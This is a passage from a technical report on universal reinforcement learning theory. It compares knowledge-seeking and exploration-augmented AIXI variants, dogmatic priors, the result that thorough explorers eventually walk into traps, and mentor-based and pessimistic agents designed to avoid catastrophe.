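where the divergence is between the true environment's predictions for that plan and the mixture's. As the agent learns, the expected gain of even its best plan shrinks towards zero, and the weight of the true environment does not. So the divergence has to vanish for every plan the agent could carry out within its horizon. For example, suppose no plan has an expected gain above 0.000001 bits and the true environment has a weight of 0.01. The divergence is then at most 0.0001 bits, and a standard inequality implies that ξ and μ differ by less than 0.006 on the probability of any event that might follow.

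The agent may still never find out which environment it is in. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment can rule this out before Tuesday. An agent whose horizon ends on Monday can predict everything it cares about without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. Some hypotheses of this kind are never ruled out, because the predicted change can always be set for a later date.

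With an infinite horizon, the expected gains may add up to infinity. Leike notes that either discounting or a prior with finite entropy prevents this. The standard weights 2^(−K) have infinite entropy because they spread so much weight over complex environments. A designer who wants an undiscounted knowledge seeker therefore has to make complex environments less probable than the standard weights do.

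None of these agents is computable. Leike and Hutter prove that, for finite horizons, a program can approximate any of them in the same weak sense as it can approximate AIXI.

### Three knowledge seekers in a maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested small versions of the three agents in a simulated maze, a ten-by-ten grid in which some tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent started in a corner and could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. Before each action, it simulated 600 possible futures, each six steps long. Aslanides and colleagues ran each agent 50 times and measured the share of reachable tiles it visited.

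They gave the agents two kinds of prior. Under the first, an agent knew the layout of the maze and was uncertain only about which tile held the dispenser. Under the second, it was uncertain about every tile separately, so it also had to learn where the walls were and how often each tile gave a reward.

With the first prior, the agents had nothing left to learn once they found the dispenser. The square and Shannon agents stayed beside it because it gave out reward irregularly, making it the only unpredictable thing in the maze. This irregularity was worth 0.81 bits per step to the Shannon agent. An observer might have mistaken the two agents for competent reward maximisers, but they would have had no reason to stay if the dispenser had given out reward every time. The information-gain agent valued all actions equally because none could teach it anything more, so it moved at random and covered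 slightly more of the maze than the other two.

With the second prior, all three agents explored more, and the information-gain agent explored considerably more. In one run it found the dispenser around step 36, ignored it, and had discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. Under this prior, an agent that has stood on an empty tile n times without a payout assigns a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the tile being empty. This is 67 per cent after one visit and 90 per cent after eight, so the agent kept learning from tiles it had already visited.

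The experiment supports the theory's account of noise, though it does not compare the three utilities cleanly. The planning method needs to know the range of possible utilities in advance, and because the Shannon agent's utility is unbounded, the experimenters had to choose an upper limit arbitrarily. Aslanides also found that calculating the exact entropy of beliefs about all the tiles under the second prior required too much computation, so the software used a substitute based on each tile's probability of being a dispenser. The clearest result may be how much the prior mattered, since the same information-gain agent stopped having any purpose under one prior and searched nearly the whole maze under the other.

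### A knowledge seeker under the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter suggest that extra exploration, similar to a knowledge seeker's, can reduce the harm from bad priors. They do not calculate how a knowledge seeker with a dogmatic prior would behave. The calculation below is new to this report and uses their weights with ε = 0.1 and the information-gain utility.

The threat of hell then has 10/11 of the weight and the ordinary mixture has 1/11. The uncertainty between them is

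(10/11) × log₂(11/10) + (1/11) × log₂ 11 ≈ 0.44 bits

Departing from π can therefore give the agent at most 0.44 bits of information about whether there is a threat. The amount may be slightly lower because the ordinary mixture also assigns some probability to a blank observation with reward 0.

Whether the agent should leave π immediately depends on how the prior represents the threat. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the threat is a single environment τ, which copies the mixture's probabilities while the agent follows π. If τ is the true environment, everything the agent sees while following π is noise, like the tosses of the known coin, so hell would not deprive it of any knowledge. The agent therefore has no reason to wait unless leaving π also looks harmful under the ordinary mixture.

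Now suppose the prior uses Leike's version of the threat, in which every environment has its own twin, and the twins outweigh the originals by 10 to 1. The mixture's predictions are exactly the same as before, and so is AIXI's behaviour. But following π now teaches the agent which pair of twins it is dealing with, and hell would end those lessons. Let g be the number of bits that the next step on π would teach. To keep the calculation simple, suppose departing teaches the agent only whether the threat is real, and if the threat turns out to be empty, the agent can still learn the g bits one step later. With geometric discounting,

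departing now is worth 0.44 + γ × g/11

following π for one more step and then departing is worth g + γ × 0.44

If γ is 0, the agent waits only if it would learn more than 0.44 bits from the next step on π. If γ is 0.99, it waits as long as it learns more than about 0.005 bits per step on π. So a far-sighted agent learns almost everything it can safely learn before taking the risk.

AIXI never deviates from π while π yields reward. If π always pulls the old lever, the rewards never run out, but a knowledge-seeking agent soon has nothing more to learn from the lever. The agent can still expect to gain up to 0.44 bits by testing whether the threat is real. A smaller ε makes the threat more probable and lowers this expected gain, for example to 0.08 bits when ε = 0.01. The gain never reaches zero, so the dogmatic prior can delay the test for a long time but cannot prevent it forever.

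This is an advantage only if the threat is false. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which makes sense because an agent in a trap has nothing more to learn. But testing whether a suspected trap is real gives the agent information. Once it has nothing left to learn from safer actions, it has no reason by its own standard to avoid the test, and if the threat is real, it will end up in the trap.

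### Compression progress

The information-gain agent wants to know which environment it is in, but it does not specifically want a simple account of that environment. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed a reward that comes closer to this. His agent keeps a compressor, a program that stores the agent's history in as few bits as it can, and tries to improve it. The agent earns the number of bits that each improvement saves:

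reward = length of the history under the old compressor − length of the same history under the new one

Aslanides considers this agent closely related to the Shannon agent because both measure utility in bits, but the two respond differently to noise. No compressor can shorten a record of fair coin tosses, so the curious agent makes no progress by watching the detuned television and stops watching it. It also stops observing anything it already compresses as well as it can, and continues to observe only patterns it is still discovering.

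Suppose the agent has stored the first million binary digits of π without recognising them, using a million bits. It then finds a 1,000-bit program that prints them all, and receives a reward of 999,000 bits without any new data. This could not happen to a universal Bayesian agent, because its mixture includes the short program from the beginning and predicts the digits almost perfectly after at most about 1,000 bits of surprise. Such an agent can learn only from percepts, since further computation would not change its predictions.

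No percept can distinguish the gravity program for the planets from the circle program, so the information-gain agent assigns no value to finding out which is right. But if the circle program is much longer, an agent that rewards itself for compression would get thousands of bits of reward for replacing it with the gravity program. Its goal therefore resembles an astronomer's wish for a better explanation, at least if shorter explanations are better. Its reward also depends on its own limitations. A sequence from a good random-number generator has a short program, but an agent that cannot find the program will treat the sequence as noise. And an agent that starts with a very bad compressor can make more progress than one that starts with a good one.

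### Which knowledge, and for whom

One reason Aslanides gives for studying knowledge seekers is that they do not depend on an arbitrary reward. He writes that knowledge is an objective quantity, up to the choice of model class and prior, but that exception is large. Testing the new lever is worth 1 bit on a machine that makes the good and bad levers equally simple to describe, and 0.07 bits on the machine that needs seven extra bits to describe one of them. Two knowledge seekers with different machines may therefore investigate quite different questions early on. The maze and the script of coin tosses show that the prior can also determine whether an agent has anything to investigate.

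The choice of machine does less damage to a knowledge-seeking agent than to AIXI, because a knowledge seeker eventually tests the mistaken parts of its prior. But this may take a very long time, and the theorems do not put a limit on how long.

The other problem, which is independent of the prior, is that the agent values information by its quantity, whatever the subject. A bit about the position of a grain of sand is worth as much to it as a bit about whether a drug cures a disease. If a beach offers a million independent bits and a clinical trial offers one, the agent studies the beach. It values people only as sources of percepts, so it would not object to an informative experiment that harmed them. Withholding reward would not deter it. A designer could give some questions more weight than others, but someone would have to choose the weights, so the agent would again need a teacher.

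## Adding exploration to a reward-maximising agent

AIXI may never correct mistakes in its prior, because it explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. A knowledge-seeking agent corrects such mistakes but does not try to maximise reward. Several agents combine the two approaches by pursuing reward most of the time and exploring according to an extra rule.

The simplest rule is to act at random now and then, but this can fail in general environments. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and a valuable discovery is possible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at those steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so there is a 29 per cent chance that it explores at none of them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* uses such rare events to explain why general environments need more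 complicated rules. Taking random actions at a constant rate, as AIQI does, solves this problem, but the agent then loses some reward forever.

### BayesExp and its bursts of exploration

Tor Lattimore described the BayesExp agent in his 2013 doctoral thesis. It behaves like AIXI until the expected information gain from the most informative plan exceeds a threshold εₜ. It then follows that plan for one effective horizon, which is the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction εₜ of the remaining discounted weight. The thresholds fall towards zero over time.

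In the two-lever example, AIXI kept about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about a lever it never pulled. BayesExp pulls that lever once the threshold is below 0.07. With γ = 0.99, a burst of exploration at that threshold lasts about 265 steps, although a single pull removes the uncertainty. BayesExp spends the remaining steps learning whatever else it can, regardless of the reward it loses.

If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rare. Between bursts, no plan has an expected information gain above the threshold, so the agent's beliefs about every plan are nearly accurate, and the plan it considers best is nearly the best. But the thresholds keep falling, so the bursts may never stop, and the agent's value can drop sharply during each one. BayesExp is therefore only weakly asymptotically optimal.

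### Inq and its expeditions

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, is the agent that Cohen and colleagues built to meet the strong criterion. It explores by means of expeditions. An m-step expedition is the plan for m steps that promises the most information. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of all lengths, including those it could have begun a few steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

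min(1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain of the expedition)

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability, it takes the action that maximises expected reward.

Unlike BayesExp, which commits to a whole expedition, Inq chooses each step separately. A three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/36 at each step, so Inq completes it at most once in 46,656 attempts. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent that always completed long expeditions would drop sharply infinitely often. As the remaining information runs out, Inq's probability of exploring shrinks to zero and its value approaches the best achievable.

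The proof requires a bounded horizon. An agent that looks further and further ahead may start to care about distant effects faster than it can learn about them. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

### Thompson sampling over environments

Thompson sampling began in 1933 as a method for bandit problems. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any countable class of environments. The agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. It does not calculate information gain, but it still explores because it sometimes draws an environment in which an untested action is best.

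The true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent draws it repeatedly and learns what that environment's best policy leads to. If another environment wrongly predicts a higher reward, the agent eventually draws that one too, tries its best policy and learns that the prediction is wrong. In the end, nearly every environment the agent draws has a best policy that is also nearly the best in the true environment.

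Leike and colleagues proved that the Thompson-sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that its expected shortfall at step t goes to zero as t grows. Bad mistakes must therefore become improbable. Weak asymptotic optimality instead requires them to become rare, and in general neither criterion implies the other. Some papers, including one by Aslanides and colleagues, describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues left open whether it is.

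They showed with a counterexample that the agent fails the strong criterion. A safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Taking a risky action twice in a row gives nothing in the true environment, but in each rival environment it unlocks a better reward after some step k. The agent can never rule out rivals with a later k, so it keeps sampling them. Each time it does, it takes the risky action twice, although turning back after the first would be better in the true environment. The second risky action reduces its value by at least (γ − γ²)/2. With γ = 0.99 that is only about 0.005, but it happens infinitely often, so the shortfall doesn't converge to zero.

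Thompson sampling explores less thoroughly than BayesExp because it tries only policies that are optimal in some environment. Suppose a cupboard contains a lamp of unknown colour, and the left door gives the reward whatever that colour is. Opening the cupboard is not optimal in any environment, so a Thompson-sampling agent leaves it closed, whereas BayesExp would eventually open it.

Even so, this exploration can lose a lot of reward. In the earlier example, one lever gives 0.995 and a slightly better one is hidden among a thousand others. Leike and colleagues calculate that a Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 loses 5 units of reward over 1,000 steps compared with an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling loses about 500, because it tries half of the levers on average before it finds the best one.

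### How Thompson sampling escapes a dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior shows what an agent can gain by exploring. In the earlier case with ε = 0.1, π always pulls the old lever and the threat τ has 10/11 of the weight, so AIXI never pulls the new lever. Suppose that every ordinary environment not yet ruled out predicts a reward of 0.9 from the new lever.

On its first draw, the Thompson sampler picks τ with probability 10/11. The best policy in τ is π, so the agent then pulls the old lever for one horizon, which is 459 steps if the horizon has to cover 99 per cent of the remaining discount weight. As Leike and Hutter showed, nothing that happens while the agent follows π changes the weight of τ, so the odds at the next draw are the same. But each new draw has a 1 in 11 chance of picking an ordinary environment. When that happens, the agent acts as if it were certain that the new lever gives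 0.9, and pulls it.

The reward of 0.9 refutes τ, so the agent never draws it again.

The first ordinary environment comes up on the eleventh draw on average, after about 4,600 steps on the old lever. The chance that the agent is still following π after 50 draws is below 1 per cent. The theorem guarantees an escape but sets no limit on how long it takes, and the wait can be much longer than this. If only 1/128 of the ordinary weight favours the new lever, each draw has a 1 in 1,408 chance of leading the agent to it. If ε is one in a million, the agent needs about a million draws. The horizons also lengthen over time, because the uncovered share has to fall to zero.

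A designer can also make Thompson sampling behave almost exactly like AIXI. Leike and colleagues point out that the mixture ξ is itself an environment on the list, so a prior can put nearly all its weight on ξ. That weight never changes, so the agent nearly always draws ξ and follows AIXI's policy. Leike and colleagues mention this prior as a way to get a Legg-Hutter score close to the maximum. But the dogmatic mixture is on the list too, and a prior that puts nearly all its weight on that mixture makes the agent copy a dogmatic AIXI for an extremely long time.

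### Optimism

An optimistic agent acts as if it is in the highest-value environment that its experience has not ruled out. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) start with a finite class of deterministic environments. The agent picks the environment and policy that together give the highest value, follows that policy until a percept contradicts the environment, and then picks again from those that remain. It doesn't use prior weights, so a dogmatic prior has no effect. In the two-lever example, the agent pulls the new lever immediately, because the highest-value environment is one in which that lever gives 0.9.

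If the chosen environment wrongly predicts the results of the agent's policy, a percept will contradict it and rule it out. This can happen at most once per environment. If no percept ever contradicts it, the agent receives exactly the reward that environment predicted. None of the remaining environments, which include the true one, predicted a higher reward under any policy, so the agent is acting optimally even if its hypothesis is false.

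This argument limits the number of steps on which the agent's value falls short of the best possible by more than a given amount. The other agents have no such limit. With ten environments and γ = 0.99, the shortfall exceeds 0.1 on at most about 2,300 steps.

In stochastic environments, a percept seldom rules out an environment completely. Sunehag and Hutter therefore drop an environment once the probability it assigns to the history falls below z times the highest probability that any environment assigns. This may discard the true environment by chance, so their guarantee holds with probability 1 − z × (number of environments − 1). With ten environments and z = 0.001, that is 99.1 per cent.

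The result extends to compact classes, but it does not cover AIXI's class. After any history, some program that fits all the percepts so far predicts a reward of 1 forever, whatever action the agent takes next. The agent could keep refuting such programs without ever running out of them.

### Acting on the simplest explanation

The minimum-description-length agent applies Ockham's razor the most literally of these agents. It acts as if the simplest environment it has not yet refuted were the true one, and switches to the next simplest when a percept contradicts it.

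This approach fails in noisy environments because observations may never rule out a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the simplest environment places a dispenser on the nearest tile and gives it a 75 per cent chance of dispensing a reward at each step, but the tile is actually empty. After ten steps without a reward, that history has a probability of about one in a million under the hypothesised environment. The probability never reaches zero, so an agent that waits for a refutation stays on the empty tile forever.

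Aslanides and colleagues use a version that weighs simplicity against fit. Each step without a payout then adds two bits to the false environment's score. If a rival environment that predicts an empty tile takes six more bits to describe, the agent moves on after the fourth step.

This version still does not explore enough. With γ = 0.99, AIXI tests the new lever if the good case takes up to six extra bits to describe. The minimum-description-length agent does not test it if the good case takes even one extra bit, because it acts on the simplest explanation alone and ignores what it might gain if another were true. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent therefore combines acting on the simplest explanation with bursts of random actions.

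| Agent | Environments covered | Kind of convergence | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Computable, with or without chance | Weak | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | Computable, with or without chance | Strong | Bounded horizon |
| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | In mean | No condition |
| Optimism | Finite or compact classes | Strong, but only with a chosen probability if there is chance | Geometric |
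| Minimum description length with random bursts | Computable and deterministic | Weak | Geometric |

### The reward seekers in the maze

In the 2017 maze experiments, Aslanides and colleagues also tested three reward-maximising agents: an approximation of AIXI, a Thompson sampler and a minimum-description-length agent. The maze and the six-step planning depth were the same as for the knowledge-seeking agents. An agent lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall, and earned an average of 75 points per step while it stayed at the dispenser.

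AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps under both priors. It explored more of the maze and earned significantly more reward when it had to learn the layout and payout rates than when it knew everything except the dispenser's location. In one larger maze with two dispensers, it kept using the worse one and never found the better one.

Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI despite its better guarantee. Each environment it sampled had the dispenser on one particular tile, so the agent walked there and waited for a full planning horizon. If the tile was more than six steps away, the agent could not plan a route to it and did nothing useful. AIXI kept moving, because each tile it found empty made the unvisited ones more likely to hold the dispenser. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per decision and a planning depth of ten, because planning in one environment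 takes less computation than planning in the whole mixture.

The minimum-description-length agent clearly beat AIXI when the dispenser gave a reward every time. But this result is weak evidence about simplicity. The candidate environments had identical programs apart from one number, so Aslanides and colleagues ranked them by the position of the tile, starting from the agent's corner. The minimum-description-length agent therefore searched nearby tiles first, while AIXI often went deep into the maze before it had finished searching them.

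In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested Inq in similar mazes, none of which contained a trap. On a ten-by-ten grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a twenty-by-twenty grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which more often sampled a dispenser location beyond its planning depth.

### Why thorough explorers come to grief

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or eventually lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. For example, an autopilot that can no longer crash its plane has probably lost control of it.

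The proof shows that such an agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often, if opportunities for it keep arising. Suppose instead that the agent carries out some plan only 100 times, although opportunities for it keep arising. A computable environment can match the true one until the 101st attempt and then give a reward of 1 forever. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it never makes that attempt in either. In the second, it therefore falls short of the best value whenever the opportunity arises, which contradicts its optimality.

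One of those plans may be dangerous, and the agent never stops trying it. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, because an agent that already gets almost the maximum loses nothing by ignoring a promise of heaven. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents when dangers remain within reach a fixed share of the time. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even without the assumption about heaven.

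An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test whether jumping from high enough would let it fly. One of the three researchers wondered about this as a child but never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

In an example from the same paper, AIXI eventually stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9 and the example's prior, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so AIXI stops trying it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this reasonable in view of their theorem, although the same behaviour makes AIXI fail the criterion.

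Neither criterion penalises an agent for ruin. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent can even satisfy the weak criterion by walking into a trap where the best policy is easy to find and the reward is very low. They also object that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The theorem that regret can grow more slowly than time applies to Thompson sampling only in recoverable environments. In these environments, an agent that switches to the best policy eventually loses almost nothing from even the worst start, so an environment with a hell does not qualify.

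### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen, Catt and Hutter respond with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, but sometimes defers to the mentor, who then chooses the action. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. With a bounded horizon, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

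Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The test favours Mentee, since only its mentor knew where the traps were, but it shows that a weak mentor can be enough. Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if its beliefs about an untried action are wrong.

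Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to prevent that as well. Their agent considers only the most probable environments, enough to make up a share β of the posterior, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those environments. This is the opposite of optimism. An agent that assumes the worst has little reason to try anything new, so this one also needs a mentor.

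To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples an environment and a possible mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates that policy's value in that environment. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

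Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result. Take any event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The constant c compares that weight with the weight of an environment μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is. The agent's class of environments only has to be rich enough to contain μ_E.

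The environment μ_E works like the threat in the dogmatic prior. Until E happens, μ_E predicts the same percepts as the true environment μ, so its weight relative to μ never changes. If β is high enough, μ_E is always among the environments the agent considers, and the worst-case value of causing E is 0. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. Pessimism is meant to make the agent avoid E because of an untested belief. The same kind of belief makes AIXI with a dogmatic prior useless, but here the mentor can disprove it. If the mentor pulls the new lever and receives 0.9, the agent learns that the lever is safe and can pull it from then on.

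### What pessimism gives up

The required level of pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01 and μ_E has 1/1,024 of that. To be 99 per cent sure that the agent will not cause E, the designer can leave out at most about a ten-millionth of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor choose every action for a long initial period, which would raise the weight of the true environment. If it rose to 0.5, the designer could leave out 50 times as much. Either way, the agent has to find the worst case among a huge number of environments, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

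The theorem applies to a first cure as well as a first catastrophe, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing either unless the mentor acts first. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, even if that action is the best available. This result holds under a condition on how hard such actions are to recognise. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among the mentor's actions. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent learns to favour the first.

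Safety now depends on the mentor's habits. The mentor does not need to recognise danger, which is an advantage over schemes that rely on a supervisor to step in. People avoid many disasters because they would never think of the complicated actions that lead to them. But if the mentor causes the catastrophe, the theorem does not guarantee safety.

### Correcting any prior or surviving

No exploration rule can give an agent both guarantees without outside help. Two environments can be identical as long as the agent follows π, even though any departure from π leads to hell in the first and is safe and brings more reward than π ever does in the second. An exploration rule can respond only to the agent's history, which is the same in both environments until the first departure. An agent that is certain to depart eventually in the second environment is therefore also certain to depart in the first,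 and so to end up in hell.

To be asymptotically optimal, an agent must eventually depart from the policy that the dogma prescribes. It will therefore overcome a false dogma, but it will also test a true one, when departing is fatal. An agent that never departs survives in both environments but misses the extra reward in the safe one. Whether AIXI departs depends on its prior, so it does well if the prior's estimate of the danger is roughly right and badly if it is not.

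A mentor helps because it may already know which environment the agent is in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this with childhood, when parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that mistakes are recoverable. A fall, for example, may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child is on its own, its beliefs should be accurate enough for it to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

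## How far the results carry over to agents that can be built

AIXI and the agents derived from it have unlimited computing power, consider an enormous class of environments and are not part of the world they act in. A real agent has none of these advantages, but its prior can still lock it into a poor policy. AIXI gets stuck because it has no evidence about actions it never takes, and a real agent lacks the same evidence.

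### Settling for an approximation

A quantity is limit computable if a program can keep printing estimates that approach it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Leike and Hutter call this kind of program an anytime algorithm, because a user can stop it at any moment and take its latest estimate. They argue that any ideal model should be at least limit computable, since an ordinary program cannot even approach anything harder.

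The universal mixture's predictions are limit computable, and so is a version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best value, but exact AIXI is not. Normalising after each percept to account for programs that stop printing keeps the predictions limit computable. Discarding all such programs does not, at least on some universal machines, because it requires knowing which programs run forever. BayesExp is not limit computable either, because it relies on exactly optimal policies, but Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable variant that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

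Letting an agent take actions whose value is slightly below the best does not correct a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, AIXI values pulling the old lever at 0.5 and pulling the new one at about 0.08, so an approximation that takes only actions within 0.01 of the best value still pulls the old lever every time.

An anytime algorithm for AIXI might run for longer than the age of the universe before it produced a sensible action, so practical designs simplify the model. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, which considers context trees up to a fixed depth instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit of a percept by checking recent bits of the history, one at a time. Each extra check usually adds two bits to the tree's description, which divides its prior weight by four. There are 458,330 trees with at most five checks in a row, but context tree weighting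 averages over all of them exactly, and the work grows only in proportion to the depth. To plan, the agent simulates random futures, mostly for actions that have looked promising so far.

MC-AIXI-CTW played games without being given their rules. In a version of Pac-Man that showed it only part of the maze, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating the pill that makes them vulnerable.

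The choice of how to encode percepts as bits replaces the choice of universal machine, since the encoding determines which patterns a small tree can express. The standard prior is not dogmatic. Each branch of a tree starts by giving 0 and 1 equal probability, so if the reward is a single bit, a tree that distinguishes the levers assigns an expected reward of 1/2 to the first pull of an untried one. But a designer can still make the prior over this small class dogmatic by putting most of the weight on a tree that represents hell with one rule, that a blank percept with reward 0 always leads to another.

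Planning only a few steps ahead also discourages exploration under ordinary priors. Suppose the agent in the two-lever example plans six steps ahead, without discounting. Staying with the old lever is worth 3. Trying the new one is worth 5.4 if it is good and 2.5 if it is bad, so the agent tries it only if the good case has a probability above 17 per cent. With γ = 0.99, the threshold was 1.2 per cent. Under a simplicity prior, the six-step planner tries the new lever if the good case takes at most two more bits to describe than the bad case, while the agent with γ = 0.99 tries it if the difference is at most six bits.

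Two environments are enough to produce dogmatic behaviour, and the calculation can be done by hand, so uncomputability is not the cause. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that for any true environment and any deterministic policy, there is a mixture that makes the policy optimal and that the agent's observations never contradict. The designer only has to be free to choose the weights and to have a class of environments that includes one that punishes departures from the policy.

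### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI is like a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and never worries that the game might alter the player. A robot, however, is part of its world, which can alter it. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth argues that researchers should state such limitations of AIXI rigorously within the theory, and expects many of them to be fixable there.

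Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Each program in its prior prints the whole history, including the agent's actions. The probability of the next percept is then

ξ(e | h, a) = ξ(h, a, e) / ξ(h, a)

where ξ is now a mixture over complete histories. In joint AIXI, unlike in AIXI, an action raises the weight of the programs that predicted it, so the agent's choices become evidence about what kind of world it is in.

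This can spoil its predictions even in a very simple environment, where the percept at each step copies the agent's action. AIXI's mixture soon learns this rule because a short program describes it, but Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never becomes reliably confident that the percept will match the action. The usual guarantee requires some program in the prior to account for the entire history, and here the history includes actions that no program can generate.

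Normalising the mixture solves the problem in deterministic environments. As long as percepts keep arriving, the probability of the correct next percept then approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes. In the copying environment, the unnormalised mixture's lasting error was therefore to leave probability for no percept arriving, rather than to assign it to a wrong percept. An agent that interprets this missing probability as the chance of death would never become confident of surviving, even though the environment only copies its actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation also solves the problem in stochastic environments, but the question is open.

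The negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions. A running joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce one of the troublesome sequences, so nobody yet knows whether it would behave badly.

### Putting the agent inside its own hypothesis class

When two AIXI agents interact, neither agent's prior contains a correct description of its environment. The prior includes only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and another AIXI is too hard to compute to be part of such an environment. The theorems about learning to predict therefore do not apply.

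*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a reflective oracle, which AIQI also needs. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will produce a given output with probability above p. For example, a program could query whether it will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability, so the program prints 1 exactly half the time.

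Ten questions to a reflective oracle, each halving the remaining range, determine the probability of a program's output to within about 0.001. If a program might never produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so the total is always 1. An agent can then use the oracle to calculate its best policy, which makes the agent one of the programs in the class that can use the oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so this agent has an anytime algorithm. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than any shown for AIXI.

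Bayesian agents of this kind learn to predict each other. In a repeated game with known rules, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. When the rules are unknown, Wyeth and colleagues' result requires the agents to use Thompson sampling, because a purely Bayesian agent may explore too little. An agent that includes itself in its prior therefore still depends on that prior. Wyeth and colleagues also concede that all the players must share one oracle, an assumption that is hard to justify for independent agents.

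Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent. They use reflective oracles and also a new oracle that answers questions about the universal mixture. The new oracle does not redistribute missing probability, but agents that use it can plan only approximately and must all share one prior.

In this setting, the simplicity prior has the new effect of favouring universes in which other agents resemble the one doing the reasoning. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent that expects its opponent to be a copy can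 treat its own cooperation as evidence that the opponent will cooperate too.

The same reasoning can strengthen a dogma. Suppose there are three levers. The old one always gives 0.5 and the third gives nothing. In a good universe, with weight 0.9, the new lever gives 0.9, and in a bad universe, with weight 0.1, pulling it ends all reward. AIXI would value the new lever at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pull it. Now let each universe also predict the agent's actions:

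| Universe | Weight | Chance of pulling the old lever | Chance of pulling the new lever | Chance of pulling the third lever |
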